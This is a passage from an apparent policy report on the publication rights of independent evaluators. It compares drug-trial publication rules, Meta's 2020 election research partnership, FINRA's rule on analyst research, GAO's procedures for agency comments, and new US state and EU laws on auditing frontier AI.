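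A deadline works well for patents because publication can do little harm once the company has filed its application. AI developers often rely on trade secrets instead, and disclosing a trade secret does not become harmless after a particular date. A deadline could still force a developer to name the passages it wants removed, but the parties would need another rule to decide whether those passages should stay secret.

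### What journal editors could enforce

In 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors revised its rules on researchers' role in study design, access to data and control over publication. Kasenda and colleagues quote the committee as saying that authors should avoid agreements that interfere with their ability to analyse the data and publish independently "when and where they choose". Editors may refuse a paper if the sponsor has asserted control over the right to publish.

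Few contracts met this standard at first. Schulman, Seils and colleagues (2002) interviewed officials at US medical schools between November 2001 and January 2002 for *A national survey of provisions in clinical-trial agreements*. According to Duke Health, only 1% of agreements at the median school required that authors have independent access to all the data from multi-centre trials. The figure was 50% for institutions that coordinated such trials. The interviews took place within months of the revision, which was too early to test whether the rules worked, but they show how far contracts had to change. According to California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds*, the US drug industry association replied that it had recently issued its own principles.

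Among the Danish trials that industry fully sponsored in 2012–13, 29 of 32 still had explicit publication constraints, although some of these were only rights of review. A sponsor can also influence an article without any special clause, through employees who are authors. Two-thirds of the articles in the sample that Kasenda and colleagues studied had at least one such author.

Editors also have little power over a sponsor that wants no publication at all. They can threaten to reject a favourable paper that the company hopes to use in its marketing. But JAMA had already accepted Dong's paper, and threatening to reject it would not have helped her.

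### Trial registration

Registration puts pressure on sponsors earlier. In 2004, the editors' committee announced that its journals would publish only trials registered before they began, so a company has to decide before it knows the result whether to register a trial. If it doesn't register, it risks being unable to publish a favorable result in a leading journal. If it registers, outsiders can notice when no results appear. Over five months of 2005, the registration rate rose by 73%.

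A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register most drug and medical device trials that are beyond the earliest phase and have at least one research site in the United States, and to post their basic results (Medical Xpress, 2015). Posting results on a public website makes it harder for the sponsor to suppress a trial by keeping it out of journals.

When the first antidepressant study appeared in 2008, some companies replied that they already posted results on their own websites or had registered the unpublished trials, according to Medical News Today. Kay Dickersin, who directed a centre for clinical trials at Johns Hopkins University, said in response that many studies were still missing from the registers.

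In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47%). In the follow-up, the equivalent figure for the older drugs was 4 of 37 (11%), which differs slightly from the 2008 count. Journals exaggerated the benefit of the newer drugs half as much as that of the older ones. They published every trial of the two newest drugs, in agreement with the FDA.

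Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two were published only in a single article, which combined their data and used a method other than the primary one to account for patients who had dropped out. Together, these choices produced a positive result, although each trial had failed on its own. The article did not give the separate figures until the fifth page of its results section.

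The follow-up lists a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 appeared in a journal in some form, but six of the eight without a number did not. This fits the idea that companies find it harder to leave a registered trial unpublished, although the unregistered trials may simply have been older, and a company that intends to publish has more reason to register. Registration did not prevent favourable rewriting, since both trials in the misleading combined article had registry numbers.

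Turner and colleagues thought it reasonable to credit the new rules with much of the improvement, but they could not rule out other causes. Antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, and might have changed anyway. The sample included only four drugs, and trials of the same drug are not independent, since one company often decides how to handle them all.

Compliance with the US law has been poor. Science (2020) investigated more than 4,700 trials and found that most large drug companies and some universities had become much better at posting results, but many other sponsors lagged, including the US National Institutes of Health, which runs the website. Healio's *Unpublished clinical trial results a violation of the covenant with participants* (2020) reports that overall compliance stayed at about 40% between March 2018 and September 2019. Officials did little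 to enforce the law, and Turner and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines.

To detect a rewritten result, outsiders need the original protocol as well as the registry entry, because the protocol shows which outcome the researchers promised to report. Companies sometimes redact parts of the protocol. In a set of protocols that Gøtzsche and colleagues obtained, the redactions were most widespread in the sections on patient outcomes, side effects and the sponsor's access to incoming data, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*. Gøtzsche said the team could find no legitimate reason for the redactions.

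## Meta and the academic study of the 2020 US election

Betty Dong's contract let a drug company block publication of her paper for years. In 2020, Facebook offered social scientists much better terms for a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics during that year's US presidential election. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, gave up the right to block their papers and let them decide the wording, but it kept control of the data. In 2024, other researchers pointed out that one of the papers did not mention a series of temporary changes Facebook had made to its news feed during the experiment.

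### The division of work

Facebook had worked since 2018 with Social Science One, an organisation that arranges academic access to the company's data. Gary King and Nate Persily negotiated with Facebook on the organisation's behalf. They announced in *New Data, New Datasets, New Research Projects* that they had chosen two of Social Science One's committee chairs, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to lead the election study. Stroud and Tucker then picked 15 more academics. Facebook (2020) said it had not selected any of the 17.

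Facebook paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company because they expected intense scrutiny and wanted no financial ties. They also declined to become temporary employees, as many academics do when they work with social media companies. This made them more independent in one respect, but it also made them rely on Meta's staff, because outsiders can't use raw user data as temporary employees can. Meta's employees therefore ran the analyses on that data, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a post from CITAP, the research centre of one of the academics. Michael Wagner, the project's official observer, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it.

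Meta's researchers helped design the studies and co-authored the papers. But in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report that the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the decisions about data analysis and the text. Meta could not block any result.

### Thirty days to identify confidential information

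Facebook said it had signed the same contract with these academics as with other researchers who use its data. The template, the *Research Data Agreement*, is public. It gives Facebook at least 30 days to read a draft "solely to identify" confidential information or personal data that the researchers need to remove. After that, the researchers have the right to publish.

The Facebook contract provides for a confidentiality review with a deadline, which is much narrower than the approval right in OpenAI's published terms. It also defines confidential information more narrowly. Information is confidential only if the contract or a written notice designates it as such, whereas OpenAI's publication clause treats any result from an unreleased model as confidential. The Facebook contract also says that the researchers are expected to publish their findings.

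The contract doesn't specify who decides when the two sides disagree about whether a passage reveals a secret. Facebook said in its announcement of the study that it could "remove" confidential information, which suggests more power than a right to identify it. King and Persily promised in *Research Data Agreement* that members of Social Science One's commission would report publicly if Facebook abused the review. An evaluator with a secret contract could not easily make that promise.

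Facebook could not suppress a finished paper under these terms. However, either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice, so Facebook could stop supplying data for the next paper.

### What preregistration prevented

The team also preregistered its studies, fixing its hypotheses and analyses in advance. It released the plans with the papers, so readers could check whether it had dropped a test or changed a measure after seeing the results. This addresses the problem that Turner and colleagues found in antidepressant trials, where articles promoted a favourable result on a secondary measure.

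Nyhan and colleagues reduced the posts that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no effects on eight main measures of political attitudes. They also checked 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 14 of the 272 would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the change to the feed had no effect on anyone. A team with no plan set in advance could have published one of those chance results as its main finding, whether to please the company or to attract attention.

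Under another rule, Meta employees who weren't on the research team couldn't learn the results until shortly before publication, so executives had little chance to press the researchers to change them.

But Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, point out that a preregistered study can still be biased if the company influences its questions or the available data. Preregistration commits the researchers to an analysis but places no obligations on the company.

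### The chronological feed experiment

Facebook's feed normally uses an algorithm to decide which posts a user sees first. Some critics blame such algorithms for political hostility and have proposed showing the newest posts first instead. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this change on users who had agreed to take part. They randomly assigned some to a chronological feed and left a control group with the usual algorithm from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

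The researchers compared what the two groups saw and surveyed their political views. One of the main outcomes was affective polarisation, or how much people dislike the other party compared with their own. Cunningham (2023), a former Facebook economist, explains that the surveys measured this by asking, for example, how warmly people felt towards Republicans on a scale from 0 to 100.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

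The experiment is good evidence about what happens when some people switch feeds for three months, but much weaker evidence about what the algorithm has done to American politics. Most participants had presumably used Facebook for years, and three months around a presidential election may be too short to undo any effect on their views. Their friends mostly kept the old feed and could keep posting whatever the algorithm rewarded. There is little reason to make companies replace an algorithm that reduces exposure to untrustworthy content and doesn't make people more hostile, but the result is also compatible with a harmful one.

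Meta interpreted the results broadly. Writing as the company's president of global affairs, Clegg (2023) said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarisation. Wagner objected that no serious person had claimed these features were the only cause, and thought parts of the statement went beyond what the papers showed. The journal *Science* also disagreed with Clegg's interpretation.

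Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. The academics had hired their own press team and refused to meet Meta's, but they still could not control how the company described the papers.

### Wagner's "Independence by permission"

Facebook had invited Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment publicly on it. He sat in on 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. In an article that Science published alongside the first papers, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but said that the project was not a model for future work with industry and that the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

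Wagner told Hendrix that the two sides often disagreed about methods and that Meta's researchers readily offered advice, but that the academics made the final choice. He did not accuse Meta of interfering with the analysis. His concerns were mostly about decisions made before it.

Some of these decisions determined which questions the academics could study. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also would not let the academics design new kinds of feed, although some had wanted to. They could compare the existing algorithm with a chronological feed, for example, but could not build and test a feed meant to reduce hostility. The published experiments therefore can't show whether a new design could have made Meta's product better for democracy, which may be the more useful question for a regulator.

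The academics also depended on Meta's employees to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He saw one episode that fits this. The lead researchers on a paper had asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta had refused. After Science accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used it. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher explained that another paper in the project used a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

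In either case, controlling the text did not help the academics. They could have written that Meta had refused to supply network data, but they did not know that a usable alternative existed, so they could not have told readers about it.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first and told Wagner that they considered these the least likely to find large effects. The first headlines accordingly suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The order was defensible because the experiments were easier to analyse and leading journals like experiments, and the academics agreed to it. But the project had planned at least 16 papers, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, by Tech Policy Press, listed only six by May 2025. With such long gaps, whoever chooses the first papers has considerable influence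 over what the public thinks the whole project found.

### How Meta and the academics replied

Clegg wrote that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout" and that Meta had no authority to restrict their findings. He quoted Wagner on the experiments' results but did not mention Wagner's verdict on the project.

Several of the academics, along with Wagner, told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and had not restricted the research or tried to influence it. That is hard to reconcile with Wagner's account of the requests Meta refused, unless refusals were rare. It is easier to reconcile with his point about know-how, because researchers can request only the data they know about.

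The best defence of the project is that nobody could have done the experiments without Meta. Wagner agreed that the academics could not have written their papers otherwise. Some of them were longtime critics of the company, and he thought the experience would help them design better rules for access to data. Outsiders can also check part of the work, because approved researchers may apply to use the project's de-identified data through an archive at the University of Michigan. They can repeat calculations with these data but can't rerun the experiments. Heiss and Freiling contrast this with research on drugs and food, where academics can often generate their own data.

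### The emergency changes to the news feed

Around the start of November 2020, Facebook began making 63 temporary changes to its feed, which it called "break glass" measures after the instruction on a fire alarm. Their main purpose was to slow the spread of false claims about election fraud. The public knows little about most of them. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write:

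- Facebook showed posts less often if its software judged them likely to be hate speech or incitement, and largely stopped doing this in early December.
- It did the same to posts with keywords about voter fraud until 30 November.
- It also demoted news publishers with low quality scores, in many cases only until some time after the election.

All this happened during the experiment by Guess and colleagues. A chronological feed doesn't rank posts, so the demotions would mainly have affected the control group. The researchers were therefore partly comparing the chronological feed with an emergency version of the algorithm.

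In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in Science, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much this mattered. They used another Meta dataset, which counts views of links to news sites, and Meta did not review their work. From 3 November, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the temporary changes might account for a considerable part of that difference.

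A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed were untrustworthy. The algorithmic feed would have had about 59. If the emergency changes had reduced the algorithmic feed's count by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The ordinary algorithm would still have shown fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but 22% fewer instead of 41%.

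This is only an illustration. The correction should probably be smaller, because the first 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election. But Bagchi and colleagues note that false claims may have surged after the vote, in which case the changes had a larger effect than the 24% suggests. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites.

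How the emergency changes affected the main result, about polarisation, is even less certain. If they made the usual feed calmer, the experiment could have missed a harmful effect of the ordinary algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues raised this possibility but could not test it because they had no data on attitudes.

According to Jackson, the original authors stood by their process and results and pointed out that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also written in the paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair general caution, but most readers would take it to refer to a hypothetical algorithm and would not guess that Facebook had changed the real one halfway through the study. Heiss and Freiling report that the authors later acknowledged that the changes could have affected the results.

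Along with the letter, Science's editors published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). It warned that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

### Whether control of the text was enough

The academics could have warned readers about the emergency changes without Meta's permission, because the Wall Street Journal had reported Facebook's plans for such measures in October 2020, before the papers came out. Yet according to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of industry control over such research, none of the original publications explicitly mentioned them. Nyhan and colleagues reported a much smaller disturbance, a server fault that weakened their treatment on 2 and 3 November.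 They could see that fault as a bump in their own data, but a deliberate change to the feed is harder to recognise without inside information.

The academics had the right to decide the wording, so if they knew about the changes, they could have disclosed them but gave only a general caution. If they didn't know enough to see the problem, that right could not help them disclose it. Either way, to correct their estimates they would also have needed to know what each change did and when it began and ended. Meta gave the full list, with dates, to a congressional committee, which did not publish it.

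Preregistration didn't help either, because the researchers could follow their plan exactly while the algorithm in the control group changed. A redaction statement would not have revealed the omission, since Meta did not need to remove anything from the draft. The limits on scope in the Hugging Face investigation were similar, except that METR and Redwood knew which dates they could not examine and told their readers.

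A better contract would have required Meta to give the researchers a dated list of every significant change to the feed during the experiment, and would have let them publish it or at least say that Meta had withheld it. With the list, they could have compared what users saw before and after each change. Comparing users' attitudes in the same way would have been harder, at least in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which measured all its survey outcomes after the election.

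Meta could instead have frozen the algorithm for the control group. That would have made a cleaner experiment, but it would have withheld protections against false election claims from thousands of people when Facebook thought its users needed them most. Listing the changes would have left the protections in place. If Meta worried that a public list would help people evade them, it could have given the list to the academics in confidence and agreed to publish it after the election.

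Such a contract would still depend on Meta wanting another study. According to Jackson, Meta had no similar partnership for the 2024 election and had made its platforms harder for academics to study. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives approved researchers a legal right to request internal data from large platforms. Heiss and Freiling consider this a promising start but report that many platforms have interpreted the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason.

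## Rules for showing a draft to the company or agency it judges

The academics who studied Facebook got their right to publish from a contract with the company. Stock analysts and government auditors in the United States also show drafts to the organisations they judge, but under written rules that those organisations don't negotiate case by case. Analysts keep their conclusions from the company until publication, while auditors show them to the agency and publish its objections.

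### The conflicts behind the rule for analysts

A stock analyst at an investment bank writes reports on companies whose shares the bank's customers might buy. A report usually gives a rating, such as "buy", "hold" or "sell", and a price target, the analyst's forecast of the share price. The bank may also hope to earn fees from the company by selling its new shares or advising it on a merger, so a "sell" rating can cost the bank those fees. In the early 2000s, US regulators accused large Wall Street firms of publishing flattering research to win such business.

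The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its current rule on analyst research, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, took effect in 2015. A firm may not tie an analyst's pay to a particular banking deal, promise a company favourable research in return for business, or let bankers supervise analysts. Nobody at the firm may retaliate against an analyst whose unfavourable report hurts the firm's business.

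Bankers may not read drafts at all. An older rule let them check a draft for factual accuracy, but FINRA ended that exception, as it explained in *Regulatory Notice 15-30*. FINRA still allows the company under review a limited factual review, even though the company has at least as strong an interest in a favorable report as the bankers do. This is presumably because a company can spot errors about itself that nobody else would notice.

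### What a company may check

FINRA requires firms to prohibit a company from reviewing a draft for any purpose except to verify facts. An analyst may send the company sections of the draft on three conditions:

1. The sections don't contain the summary, the rating or the price target.
2. The analyst's firm has already given the complete draft to its own legal or compliance staff.
3. If the research department later wants to change the rating or the price target, it must justify the change in writing and get written authorisation from legal or compliance staff.

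The firm must keep the drafts and the final report for three years after publication.

The rule doesn't explain why the company may not see the conclusions, but two reasons are obvious. A company that doesn't know its rating has nothing definite to lobby against, and anyone who learned a rating or price target early could trade on it, since both can move the share price. FINRA also dropped a provision that had let firms notify a company of a change in its rating, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *WilmerHale discusses a bold new regulatory landscape for research* (2015).

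Suppose an analyst values a company's business at $10 billion, subtracts $6 billion of debt and divides the rest by 100 million shares to get a price target of $40. The shares trade at $48, so the analyst plans a "sell" rating. The company sees only the section on debt and replies, with documents, that it repaid $1 billion last month. The target rises to $50, and the rating might become "hold". Compliance staff have the original draft, so they can see that the correction explains the whole change. If the analyst asked for a target of $65 instead, they would want an explanation for the other $15.

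The third condition is useful because a factual correction can justify changing a conclusion, and a ban on all later changes would force analysts to publish ratings they no longer believed. But compliance staff work for the bank, so the bank is checking its own conduct. A company also has more reason to point out errors that make it look bad than errors that flatter it, so even an honest factual review can make ratings too favourable over many reports.

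Readers don't see what the company said about the draft, but they can roughly check a firm's ratings as a whole. Every report with a rating must state the percentage of the firm's covered securities rated "buy", "hold" and "sell", and the percentage of companies in each group that were banking clients in the past year. If clients make up 40% of the "buy" group and 5% of the "sell" group, a reader has some reason to be suspicious, although successful companies may simply need more banking services.

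A firm that stops covering a company must also tell its customers and publish a final report with a final rating or, if that is impracticable, give its reason for stopping. By contrast, a company could leave the exercise behind METR's report on four AI developers without the public finding out.

There is only indirect evidence of how well the rule works. GRIP's *FINRA Rule 2241*, a page of regulatory news, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended special obligations that 12 firms had accepted in a settlement over analyst research, partly because FINRA had since adopted this rule. This shows that the SEC has some confidence in the rule. The page also reports that FINRA fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million for disclosure and supervisory failures, which shows that firms still break rules on research. Neither case shows whether analysts write more honestly because companies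 can't see the rating.

### How auditors obtain and answer comments

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and writes the standards that auditors of federal, state and local programmes use. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits (audits of how well a programme works) that began on or after 15 December 2025.

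*Government Auditing Standards* requires auditors to ask the responsible officials for their views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations. The auditors include the officials' written comments, or a summary of them, in the report. If officials comment only orally, the auditors write a summary and let the officials check it. When a comment conflicts with the draft, the auditors must assess it. They change the report if the comment is valid and the evidence supports it, and otherwise explain in the report why they disagree.

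Officials may therefore comment on the draft, but their approval isn't required. If they refuse to comment or take unreasonably long, the auditors may publish anyway and tell readers that the agency did not comment. Under OpenAI's published terms, however, an evaluator who gets no answer can't publish, because it needs written approval.

Federal law adds two requirements for GAO's own reports, both in *31 USC 718*, *Availability of draft reports* (2021). GAO may allow an agency more than 30 days to comment only if the agency shows that it needs longer. The final report must state any significant change that GAO made to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of the agency's comments on a draft, and give the reasons. If METR and Redwood had worked under this law, they would have had to disclose any significant change they made to a finding because of OpenAI's comments, but they might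 still have been able to change emphasis and tone without giving details.

An agency can also influence a report before GAO drafts it. GAO meets agency officials at an "exit conference" to confirm the key facts and may discuss its likely recommendations there. GAO says its recommendations take account of comments it receives during and after this meeting. The law covers changes from one draft to the next, so it doesn't apply when GAO drops a recommendation before writing the first draft.

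### A disputed report on the consumer bureau

In 2025, members of Congress asked GAO to review cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer protection law for financial products. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) describes what happened when it asked the bureau for information and comments:

- On 28 May 2025, GAO requested documents and written answers. The bureau declined to meet, citing lawsuits over the cuts. It agreed to reply in writing and got several extensions, but never answered the questions.
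- On 12 June, GAO sent a draft briefing and asked for a response the next day. The bureau replied on 17 June that it had concerns about accuracy, but identified no error.
- On 28 August, GAO sent the draft report. It later extended the deadline for comments to 22 September.
- On 22 September, the bureau sent a letter that called the report inaccurate, biased and incomplete. The letter did not specify which facts were wrong.
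- On 23 September, GAO asked whether the bureau would add anything. It said no.

GAO published the report on 27 January 2026, with the bureau's letter attached. It answered the letter in the main text and stood by its facts, which came from court filings and other public documents.

The bureau had complained that GAO's deadlines were "limited and arbitrary". That is fair for the draft briefing, which it had one day to review, but it had 25 days for the report. Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026) also quotes the bureau blaming "hyper-partisan Democrat Members" for the review. All five members who requested it were Democrats. Their party is relevant to why GAO examined the bureau, but not to whether a date in a court filing is correct.

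Readers of the report can judge the objection for themselves and see that it identifies no errors. If the bureau could have made the same complaint privately to an evaluator who needed its approval, it might have delayed the report indefinitely without naming an error. Still, this was an easy case for GAO because the report listed events and left their effects to a later study, so there was little interpretation to dispute. Publishing an agency's objection would help readers less if it were a detailed technical argument that only specialists could assess.

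Agencies act on most of GAO's recommendations, although GAO can't force them to. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) reports that they had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) gives a similar figure for proposals on duplication and cost savings, with Congress and agencies having at least partly addressed 1,662 of 2,148. These figures suggest that agencies take the reports seriously, but they don't show that publishing comments is the reason. Auditors may also prefer recommendations they expect an agency to accept.

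### Leaving out confidential material

The *Government Auditing Standards* also require auditors who leave out information because it is classified or too sensitive to publish to tell readers that they left something out and why. They must consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices, and reword the report if readers might otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. Auditors can put the details in a separate report for people allowed to see them.

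The duty to reword goes further than a redaction statement like the one in AEF-1. Suppose a report says that a company's monitoring caught nine of ten attacks, but leaves out, for security reasons, a kind of attack that the monitoring always misses. An evaluator could keep the sentence and add that a redaction affected the report's conclusions, but an auditor would also have to change the sentence, perhaps to "caught nine of ten attacks of the kinds described here", because the original is misleading.

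As an exception, the report need not mention an omission if the omitted information isn't necessary to meet the audit's objectives. As with METR's redaction statements, a narrow set of questions therefore leaves more room for undisclosed omissions. The auditing standards reduce this problem a little. According to GAO's *Report Content*, auditors with limited objectives should state which issues they did not cover if readers could assume a broader audit.

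Agencies have to check drafts for secrets, and this can take a long time. Congress was worried enough about delays at the Department of Defense to order a series of reports on them. In the last one, from February 2025, GAO counted the reviews that the department completed between May and November 2024:

| Type of review | Number | Later than 30 days | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the draft | 82 | 55% | 42 days |
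| Check for sensitive information | 33 | 88% | 54 days |
| Check for classified information | 6 | 67% | 74 days |

GAO extended the comment deadline on 38 of these reports, and the department met the new deadline for only 13. The department asked for six extensions on one report and missed all six deadlines. GAO published three reports without the department's comments, a step GAO called unusual.

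The auditor can't deal with a late check for classified information as easily as with late comments, because it has no authority to decide what is classified. The confidentiality review therefore gives the department more power to delay a report than the right to comment does, even though the department can use its comments to object to the findings. An AI developer that wanted to delay a report could likewise do so most easily by taking a long time to check it for confidential information.

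The department has some good reasons for its delays. Several of its parts may need to read a draft, and it said review by senior leaders caused the most delay. It also said it met the deadline when GAO marked the passages that might be classified before sending a draft. GAO had not tracked this, but since August 2024 it has told its staff to add such marks. AI evaluators could easily mark passages that might contain secrets, which would give a developer less reason to spend weeks on a passage that contains none.

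### Hidden conclusions and published disagreement

The two professions protect different stages of the work.

| | Stock analysts | GAO auditors |
|---|---|---|
| What the subject sees | Parts of the draft, without the summary, rating or price target | The draft with its findings, conclusions and recommendations |
| What it may comment on | Facts | Anything |
| Who decides on changes | The research department, with legal or compliance approval for a later change of rating or target | The auditors |
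| What readers learn about the exchange | Nothing, as far as the rule requires | The subject's comments, the auditors' reasons for disagreeing, and significant changes |

Withholding the conclusions prevents some pressure on the analyst, but readers have to trust that it worked. It also means that if the facts are right but the rating rests on a mistake in reasoning, the company can't point this out until customers have read the report. GAO lets agencies point out such mistakes before publication and accepts that some will use the chance to complain about an unwelcome conclusion.

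AI evaluators would find it hard to hide their conclusions from a developer that also checks for confidential information, because the developer needs to read every passage that might contain some, and a test score often reveals the conclusion. Analysts have less of this problem because listed companies must publish their accounts, so a good report can rely mostly on public information. METR came close to the analysts' method when it had four developers clear confidential facts before it wrote its public report, though it later showed them the whole draft.

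Published disagreement suits AI evaluations better, because the developer can read everything and object to anything without controlling the result. But if the developer supports an objection with confidential evidence, the evaluator can't explain publicly why it disagrees, and readers see a confident reply with no proper answer. An evaluator could reasonably refuse to print a claim based on evidence it isn't allowed to discuss, or at least warn readers about the restriction.

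### What a private evaluator can't copy

FINRA's rule applies to all the brokerage firms it oversees, so a company that dislikes the rule can't avoid it by choosing another of those firms. FINRA can also fine firms that break the rule. An AI evaluator could promise to keep its conclusions private and store its drafts for three years, but no regulator would inspect the drafts.

GAO doesn't need an agency's permission to publish, and federal law gives it a right to the records it needs, whereas an AI evaluator usually has only the rights in its contract. When the consumer bureau refused to supply documents, citing the lawsuits, GAO replied that litigation did not limit its right to records.

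The legal right doesn't guarantee that GAO gets the records. For *DOGE* (2026), GAO tried to find out what access the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had to computer systems at six agencies. Four reported access to more than 23 systems but gave too little information for GAO to determine the extent of that access. The other two did not say which systems were involved. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) reports that some agencies cited lawsuits, while the general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration disputed GAO's authority to do the audit. The consumer bureau called the audit a "fishing expedition", according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. Two agencies also said they had found no security incidents, but GAO could not verify this because they withheld the systems that would show it.

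After 18 months, GAO had few answers about the data, but it could name the agencies that had withheld records and publish their reasons with its reply. An AI evaluator can do less if its contract makes the terms of access confidential. But GAO's power is limited when an administration is willing to accept the criticism. The White House budget office has resisted GAO's requests, and a 2026 directive could lead agencies to use its recommendations less, according to the Daily Herald.

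Auditors must also sometimes bypass an agency's managers. If the law requires managers to report fraud or a breach of the law to outside authorities and they fail to do so, the *Government Auditing Standards* direct auditors to tell those who govern the agency first. If the agency still doesn't report it, the auditors must do so themselves, even if they have since resigned or been dismissed. An AI evaluator who finds a severe danger may have no such authority to report to.

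But much of GAO's procedure needs no special legal power. A developer and an evaluator could agree that the developer has 30 days to comment, and that the report will include the developer's reply and list the significant changes made after it commented. They could also agree that if the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator may publish everything except passages the evaluator has marked as possibly confidential, which the developer could still delay.

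## Audit laws and public testing of frontier AI

AI evaluators lack the Government Accountability Office's legal right to records, but starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor the records it needs and publish the auditor's report. California and New York regulate the same companies without requiring an audit. In the European Union, developers that sign a voluntary code promise to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models.

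### Four sets of rules

The three state laws apply mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws deal with catastrophic risk, which New York and Illinois define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

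California acted first. Its governor signed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York has a similar law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which it will enforce from January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

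The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code that year, but Meta refused.

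| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | No duty | No duty | Yearly audit of compliance | Duty to have one before release, with two exceptions |
| Who selects and pays | Developer, if it wants an evaluation | Developer, if it wants an evaluation | Developer selects and may pay, but not according to the result | Developer selects, and the parties settle payment |
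| Who writes the conclusions | Developer | Developer | Auditor, though the developer publishes a summary | Evaluator in its own report, developer in its report to the regulator |
| What the developer may remove from its own documents | Trade secrets, details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws require it to remove | As in California | As in California | From the public summary, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
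| What it may remove from an outsider's report | No rule | No rule | The same as from its own documents | No list of grounds, but existing duties of confidentiality apply |
| Who sees the full version | Developer | Developer | Auditor and developer | The regulator sees the developer's own report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

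### When no law requires an audit

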